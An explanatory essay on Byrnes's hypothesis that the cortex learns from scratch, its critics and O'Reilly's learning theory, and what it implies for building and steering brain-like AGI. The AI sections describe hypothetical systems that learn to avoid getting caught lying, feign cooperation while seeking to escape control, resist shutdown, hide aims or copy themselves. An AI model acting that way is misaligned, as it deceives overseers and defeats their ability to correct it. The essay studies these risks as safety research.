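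This is good evidence that genes influence adult values, but heritability doesn't show how they do it. A reader of Miller's essay pointed out that the number of feet a person has is hardly heritable. Genes build the feet, but most people who lack one lost it in an accident, so nearly all the variation comes from the environment. But playing basketball is probably heritable, partly because height is, and that doesn't require any gene to refer to basketball.

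Byrnes told Miller that he finds twin studies convincing and often mentions them himself. In his view, people inherit different innate rewards, which lead them to learn different desires. He likes a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River, his neighbour and thousands of other things. There can't be a separate gene for each, but genes that affect taste or the sense of beauty could influence many of them. He guesses that describing the innate rewards would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions.

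To see how this would work in the learning formula, suppose two women learn to predict how it feels to let a friend down. Both have a learning rate of 0.5, but genes make the innate signal 1 in the first woman and 0.4 in the second. After one experience their weights are 0.5 and 0.2, and after three they are 0.875 and 0.35. The gap between the weights grows towards 0.6, so the first woman ends up caring much more about her promises, though neither inherited a concept of a promise.

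Now suppose both women have a signal of 1, but genes give one a learning rate of 0.5 and the other 0.25. Their weights are 0.5 and 0.25 after one experience, and 0.875 and about 0.58 after three. The gap is largest after two experiences and then shrinks, because both weights approach 1. In this simple model, inherited differences in learning speed matter most early on, unlike inherited differences in drives, which have lasting effects.

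One of Miller's main objections is that if genes supplied only a starting point and experience did the rest, heritability should fall as people grow up. Yet the heritability of intelligence rises from about 0.2 in infancy to about 0.8 in adulthood. Byrnes isn't surprised by this, because people need time to find the ideas and ways of life that suit their innate rewards. A girl whose drives would make authoritarian politics attractive to her can't adopt such views until she hears about them. He also expects some drives to change with age without any learning, as the sex drive does at puberty.

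His explanation is plausible, but intelligence isn't a value, and the pattern is less regular for other traits. Miller cites a study in which the heritability of helpful behaviour rose between the ages of two and seven, but also an analysis in which the heritability of personality fell slightly with age. Byrnes also admits that he doesn't know what sort of innate reward would make a person sympathetic to authoritarianism, so he has so far shown only that such an explanation is possible.

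The twin studies can also understate the role of learning because, as another commenter noted, they nearly always compare people within one culture. If everyone in a country learns the same value, it hardly varies there and contributes almost nothing to the calculation. A small family effect therefore doesn't mean culture has little influence on what people value.

### Building a spine and finding a concept

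Miller also rejects Turner's argument about access. He says genes don't have to examine an adult brain to find the concept of death, any more than they have to examine a spine to build one. Genetic variants produce slightly different animals, and selection keeps those that do better. Miller thinks Turner's argument, if sound, would also rule out the evolution of hearts and retinas.

This shows that Turner's argument can't set a general limit on evolution, though Turner didn't intend it to. Genes can direct nerves and muscles to a spine because it grows in the same place in everybody, whereas the location of a learned concept varies from person to person. Turner accepts that evolution has shaped people to avoid death and to care more about their own group, and denies only that it did so with a circuit that detects thoughts about death or the group. Byrnes doubts that people have an innate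 fear of death at all, as opposed to fears of particular dangers such as heights.

Miller also cites brain scans showing that genetic differences affect how cortical areas connect to each other and how much insulation covers their fibres. He says this contradicts the claim that the cortex starts out random. Byrnes replies that the claim is only about local connections, and the scans don't show the strengths of individual synapses.

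Drives, settings and large-scale wiring can explain many inherited differences, but a gene that changed how people feel about one learned concept and nothing related to it would be a serious problem for Byrnes. For example, it might make people hate debt more than others with the same experience of it, without making them more anxious, cautious with money or sensitive to disapproval. He could always invent a drive that affected only debt, so he would need to say beforehand which drives he thinks exist and what else each should influence.

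An experiment on mice could test the access problem more directly. Starting at birth, researchers would silence the neurons that respond to company. They would let the mice grow up together and learn to recognise their cage-mates, then switch the neurons back on. Byrnes should expect the neurons to respond at once to innate signs of company, but to respond more to a cage-mate than to a stranger only after further learning. If the neurons responded more to a cage-mate behind a glass screen at the first meeting after they were switched back on, the drive would have reached a learned concept without a supervisor to train the connection.

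## What the hypothesis implies for building and controlling AI

Byrnes draws two conclusions about AI from his hypothesis, and either could be true without the other. If most of the brain is a learning algorithm that starts without knowledge, engineers could copy that algorithm without first explaining everything an adult brain does, so brain-like AGI may be closer than the brain's complexity suggests. But the copy would form its own concepts during training, so its makers would have trouble giving it a goal.

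### How much neuroscience would engineers need?

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes argues that a learning algorithm is much simpler than what it learns. A program that trains an image network can fit in a few pages, but the trained network may have 100 million weights, and nobody can explain step by step how they let it recognise a fish. Byrnes expects engineers to build a brain-like AGI in the same way, long before anyone can explain how an adult brain does most of what it does. He therefore disagrees with people who think brain-like AGI is centuries away because the brain is so complicated.

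Engineers could also leave out a lot of the brain. A machine doesn't need circuits for vomiting, and probably doesn't need a sense of smell. Byrnes notes that some people without a cerebellum live independently and hold down jobs. He adds that infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage, which suggests that some of the brain's architecture is dispensable too, though most babies who have strokes don't recover so well. Engineers could copy the rest of the large-scale wiring from published maps without working out why it is arranged that way.

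However, the hypothesis doesn't guarantee a simple learning algorithm. A cortex with 50,000 different algorithms would still learn from scratch, and understanding them all could take centuries. Byrnes expects simplicity on separate grounds. He argues that a learner able to invent quantum mechanics must rely on very general regularities. That is plausible, but even a simple algorithm can be hard to discover, and he says it might take five years or a hundred. He guesses 5 to 25 years for the whole project, but says it could take more or less.

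### O'Reilly's theory

Randall O'Reilly, a neuroscientist who agrees with Byrnes that the cortex learns from scratch, thinks he already knows how it learns. O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, says a theory must approximate a general learning method powerful enough for human-level intelligence, run on known brain circuits, and explain the chemistry at the synapse. He claims that only his own theory, the temporal derivative model, meets all three requirements, and calls this conclusion "deliberately provocative".

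O'Reilly sees just one candidate for the first requirement, backpropagation, which engineers use to train nearly all modern networks. It works backwards from an error in the output to calculate how each weight contributed. Many scientists believe that neurons can't do this. O'Reilly proposes that the same neurons carry a prediction at one moment and the outcome a moment later, and that the change in a neuron's activity between the two serves as its error signal.

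Suppose a neuron in a middle layer receives 1 from the senses plus half the activity of an output neuron. The output neuron first predicts 0.4, so the middle neuron's activity is 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2. Then the outcome arrives and drives the output neuron to 1, which raises the middle neuron to 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The rise of 0.3 equals the output's error, 0.6, multiplied by the strength of the connection, 0.5. Backpropagation would give the middle neuron the same number if the connection from the middle neuron to the output also had a strength of 0.5. Neurons have no obvious way to make the two strengths match, which neuroscientists call the weight transport problem. O'Reilly claims only that his method comes close to backpropagation.

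He thinks the two moments come from the pulvinar, the part of the thalamus that may also help newborns look at faces. Many ordinary connections from higher areas of cortex produce a prediction there. A few very strong connections from lower areas fire in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds and replace it with what happened. The pulvinar sends both states back to the cortex. This agrees with Byrnes's view that the thalamus runs part of the cortex's learning algorithm.

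A synapse also has to detect whether activity has risen or fallen. O'Reilly proposes that two enzymes compete in it, one that follows recent activity quickly and one that follows it slowly. Suppose both have settled at 25 when activity jumps to 50. If the fast enzyme moves half of the way in the next instant and the slow one a tenth, they reach 37.5 and 27.5. The synapse strengthens because the fast one is higher. If both have settled at 50 and activity drops to 25, they reach 37.5 and 47.5, and the synapse weakens. If activity stays the same, the synapse doesn't change.

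Jang and colleagues (2026) tested this on neurons outside a living brain. They stimulated the cells on both sides of a synapse at 25 or 50 pulses a second for 100 milliseconds, then at 25 or 50 for another 100, and repeated the pattern ten times. The synapses strengthened when the rate rose, weakened when it fell, and showed no net change when it stayed constant. O'Reilly points out that constant stimulation at 50 pulses a second involved the most activity, so it should have had the largest effect on the older view that synapses strengthen when both cells are very active.

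That result is striking, but it doesn't show that the pulvinar produces such patterns or that the cortex uses them to learn. O'Reilly also cites Jang and colleagues as a source for the model, so their experiment is not an independent check. He admits that researchers still need to test his theory against its rivals. In one rival, predictive coding, separate neurons carry the error signals, but O'Reilly sees no good evidence that they do. His first requirement is also open to question, because backpropagation's success on computers doesn't show that it evolved in the brain.

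Byrnes is more sceptical of the whole approach. Researchers have proposed many supposedly realistic substitutes for backpropagation, but he doubts that neurons can easily train several layers at once, which was one of his reasons for expecting random layers in the cortex. If O'Reilly is right, the brain needs random layers less. O'Reilly's theory would therefore support Byrnes's claim that the learning rule is simple but weaken the argument from random wiring.

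### What would still be hard

O'Reilly has implemented his rule in a simulation called Axon, which he says learns a wide range of tasks. Nobody has got human-level intelligence from it, so even if the rule is right, something else is missing, perhaps the right architecture, enough computing power or suitable training signals.

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes guesses that only a few signals are necessary. A system that knows nothing needs a drive to explore, or it will never learn enough to see why exploring is useful. Curiosity alone might leave it studying the shapes of clouds forever, so it may also need a drive to attend to people and their speech. Byrnes thinks a competent researcher might get this right in a couple of tries, or might find it very hard. He expects the remaining engineering to add only a couple of years.

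Readers of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) questioned how much the brain's algorithm would achieve by itself. Byrnes had contrasted a person who learns to drive in a week with the 15 years and five billion dollars that engineers have spent on teaching a machine. They pointed out that the person has already spent years moving around and watching cars, and that people have spent a century adapting roads to human drivers. These objections are compatible with learning from scratch, but they mean that a copied cortex would need a lot of experience before it could learn so fast. One reader also attributed the person's speed partly to pretraining by evolution. If that reader is right, engineers who copied the algorithm without the inherited weights would get a slower learner.

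### Giving a goal to a system that learns its concepts

A brain-like AGI's world-model might include the usual colour of tyres, a trick for solving a certain kind of equation and the skills of a great speechwriter. All of this would be stored as unlabelled connections, so a programmer couldn't simply write "cure Alzheimer's disease" as its goal. Byrnes says evolution couldn't build in a desire for many descendants for the same reason, and produced simpler drives instead.

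A programmer can do the same by writing a reward function, a small piece of code that strongly influences what a system learns to do. AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it would become skilled at losing if the signs were reversed.

Writing a reward function for honesty is much harder, because a program that checks only outward behaviour can punish only the lies it detects. The example of the man with the letters about his debts also applies here, with lies in place of letters, detectable lies in place of letters about debts, and a penalty in place of the lender's visit. After six lies, alternating between detectable and undetectable, the weight for being detectable has risen to 0.72 and the weight for lying has fallen to 0.14. The system has learned to avoid getting caught, but has little aversion to lying itself.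 In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that nearly all the reward functions researchers use have this flaw, and that a capable system trained on one would eventually pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control.

Engineers now deal with bad behaviour by switching the system off, changing the reward or the training, and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work until a system can plan well enough to treat being switched off as an obstacle. It might then hide its aims or copy itself elsewhere. Many different goals give an agent reason to keep running and gain resources, which AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. Byrnes limits this claim to agents that care about the state of the world well into the future. He thinks such agents could care about other things too, as people care about keeping a promise.

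### Three classes of drive

Byrnes divides the drives that programmers might install into three classes:

- Class A contains whatever a system needs in order to become generally intelligent, perhaps including curiosity.
- Class B contains all other human drives, such as those behind compassion, guilt, hunger and fear of spiders.
- Class C contains drives found in no animal, such as one to increase the balance of a particular bank account.

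He puts social drives in Class B because some people with little compassion or guilt understand the world well and carry out elaborate plans. His evidence includes two people he has known. He concedes that such people still have some social drives, since they would rather manipulate people than toys, so they don't show that a mind could become intelligent without any social drives.

Byrnes expects developers, by default, to combine a learning algorithm with Class A and Class C. They need Class A for the system to work at all. Nobody knows how compassion works in the hypothalamus, and developers can impress customers and colleagues without finding out. A Class C drive, such as one to increase a bank balance, is easy to write and would give good results at first, but it would fail badly once the system was clever enough to borrow money or hack the bank. Byrnes hopes to prove his prediction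 wrong by giving developers something better to install.

Hawkins is less worried, because he thinks a neocortex without the older parts of the brain would have no desires and would be as harmless as a map. Byrnes agrees that a world-model alone has no desires. A reinforcement learner whose reward is always zero never learns to pursue anything. But he points out that developers want machines that get things done, so they will add a source of motives, and safety depends on what they add.

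### Two routes to a safe system

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes describes two ways to build AGI. On the "controlled AGI" route, the designers choose a particular goal, such as designing a better solar cell without causing a disaster, and try to give the system that goal. On the "social-instinct AGI" route, they find out how the drives behind human compassion and fairness work and build them into the system, leaving out the drives for spite or power. They wouldn't know exactly what goals the system would develop, but would trust the process that produced them.

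Byrnes recommends working on both. He is somewhat more hopeful about social instincts, because such drives sometimes produce kindness in people, while there is no example of a controlled AGI in nature. But an AI with these drives would grow up differently from any person, its drives would probably be an incomplete copy of human ones, and it might have ten times as many neurons. Its makers therefore couldn't assume it would behave as people do. They would need a theory of how drives and experience produce a conscience, which nobody has.

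A good upbringing would not be enough to make a brain-like AGI safe. People have raised chimpanzees and wolves with great affection, and some later attacked them. The AGI would also keep learning after its makers released it, so Byrnes expects its drives and the environment it encounters to matter more in the long run than its childhood. Its childhood could still matter if the system did something irreversible early on, or rewrote its own code to keep its first desires.

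### Designing the reward function

Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. In his 2025 post, he called for a field devoted to reward function design. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* describes the January 2026 revision of his series, in which he added the topic to his list of recommended research programmes. He gave it four stars out of five, or five for work aimed directly at safety.

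One idea is to reward or punish what a system thinks as well as what it does. Byrnes believes the brain does this. The brainstem can detect a large spider in view, but not one that has crawled behind the sofa. If the brain punished only what the brainstem detects, a person could feel better by closing their eyes. In his account, a Thought Assessor that learned from visible spiders also responds to the thought of a hidden one, and the brainstem then sends a real punishment. He thinks sympathy for an absent friend works similarly.

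A machine might likewise receive a penalty for thinking about deceiving someone, even if nobody could catch it. But its designers would need a reliable detector for such thoughts. Another problem is deciding how long to let the reward shape the system's desires. If the designers let this go on too long, the system learns to exploit mistakes in the reward function, but if they stop it early, the system may apply its half-formed desires to new situations in ways they didn't foresee. Byrnes says he has no good solution.

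Some neuroscientists doubt that the brain uses reinforcement learning. Byrnes thinks their doubt depends mostly on how broadly they define the term. The brain qualifies if the term includes any system that repeats what turned out well, but not if it means only the algorithms that AI researchers now use.

Asterisk is sympathetic to studying the brain's steering circuits and suggests comparing them in related species with different social instincts. But it warns that even a perfect understanding of these circuits might not help anyone steer a machine much more intelligent than people.

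### Reading the learned model

If researchers could label the concepts in a trained system, they might attach a goal to the right one and check for dangerous plans. The attempt to understand trained networks from the inside is called interpretability. Byrnes supports it, but gives four reasons not to rely on it:

1. Some of what a system learns may have no clear description, such as the thousands of small habits that make a salesman charming.
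2. There would be millions of entries to examine.
3. The system would keep learning, so its concepts and desires would change after the researchers had studied them.
4. A company that kept pausing its system for inspection could lose to one that didn't.

To illustrate the second problem, suppose a world-model has ten million entries and an expert needs ten minutes for each. At 2,000 working hours a year, the job would take one person over 800 years.

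Software can do some of this work. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had the language model GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Only a little over 1,000 of the explanations scored at least 0.8 out of 1 on a test of how well each predicted its neuron's activity. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found millions of patterns in one of the company's models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened that pattern, the model kept mentioning the bridge.

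The bridge experiment shows that researchers can sometimes find a learned concept and use it to change what a system does without understanding everything else in the network. That answers part of Byrnes's second doubt, because a programmer who wants to set one goal needs to find only a few concepts. Checking that a system has no dangerous plans is harder, since the researchers may not know what to look for. The experiment also doesn't address the third doubt, because it used a model whose weights no longer changed. The fourth doubt is about competition, and better tools could help with that only by making inspection faster.

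### Why language models complicate the picture

Learning from scratch doesn't by itself make it impossible to direct a system towards a learned concept. Language models also start from random weights and end up with unlabelled concepts, but a programmer can ask one to fix a memory leak, and it usually won't do so by deleting the whole program. The model has learned from text in which people use words for their concepts, so its users can refer to those concepts with the same words.

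Byrnes accepts that this may make language models easier to direct, though he doesn't consider the problem solved even for them. He thinks the advantage comes from imitating people and would disappear in a system that got its abilities from reinforcement learning. A reader of his 2025 post disagreed, arguing that imitation gives a model many possible ways to behave and that reinforcement learning contributes most to its safety by selecting among them. If so, rewards can work well on concepts that a system already has. Developers of a brain-like AGI might try to let it learn about the world first and shape its motives afterwards, although it would need some drives from the beginning in order to learn.

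The two kinds of system may also become more alike. Byrnes says his argument about punishing detected lies applies equally to future language models if most of their ability comes from reinforcement learning. In that case, reward function design could matter even if no one copies the brain.

It is also uncertain which kind will reach general intelligence first. Byrnes expects the field to return to agents that learn mainly by reinforcement, and names Yann LeCun, Rich Sutton and David Silver as prominent researchers who agree. Asterisk notes that no current AI can learn fully continuously, as a person does. However, many researchers think a large enough language model won't need to, and these models have become much better at working unaided since Byrnes gave his low opinion of them in January 2026. Asterisk concedes that if language models are enough for general intelligence, we can learn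 little about AI safety from Byrnes's account of the brain.

### Should researchers publish the brain's learning rules?

Byrnes wishes everyone would stop trying to work out the details of the brain's learning algorithms until safety research has made much more progress. He thinks the details would help people make AI powerful but would hardly help them make it safe. O'Reilly, who also works for the Astera Institute, has published such details, along with simulations that anyone can run in a web browser.

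One reader of Byrnes's series argued that safety researchers need some of this knowledge. Many of them study networks trained by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. If the brain learns completely differently, he said, such networks might not develop human-like motives even with a human-like upbringing. Byrnes replied that once anyone understands the details, hundreds of groups will soon be able to build dangerous systems. He said some safety work may have to wait until then, but he saw no reason to bring that moment forward. The reader answered that he didn't need the details, only to know whether the brain does some form of gradient descent.

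If O'Reilly is right, it does, because backpropagation is how engineers calculate the steps for gradient descent. This discovery would also be less dangerous than Byrnes's general warning suggests, since engineers already have an exact form of backpropagation. They have more to gain from discovering how the brain does things their systems don't, such as learning continuously, and Byrnes's case for keeping quiet is stronger for those discoveries.

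### If the cortex has some innate content

If evolution did give the visual cortex some edge detectors, engineers could leave them out and let training produce them, as it does in image networks. The concept of Alzheimer's disease would still form during training, so writing a goal that refers to it would be just as hard. Even if evolution had pretrained the cortex extensively, an adult would have learned most of their concepts, and a programmer who copied the cortex would still face an enormous, unlabelled store of concepts.

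The estimate of how much engineers need to learn from neuroscience is less certain. If children learn quickly because they inherit many weights, the learning algorithm alone would need more experience to reach the same level. Engineers might make up for that with more data and computing power. Otherwise they would have to measure the weights in a real brain, which is much more work than copying a map of its areas.

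Innate motives in the cortex would matter more. If the cortex contained the circuits for compassion, engineers who copied it closely might unintentionally copy some compassion too, and Byrnes would have less reason to expect the system to have motives unlike ours. But if they copied only the learning algorithm and started it with random weights, they would leave those circuits out, and the system's motives would again depend on the reward function they wrote.
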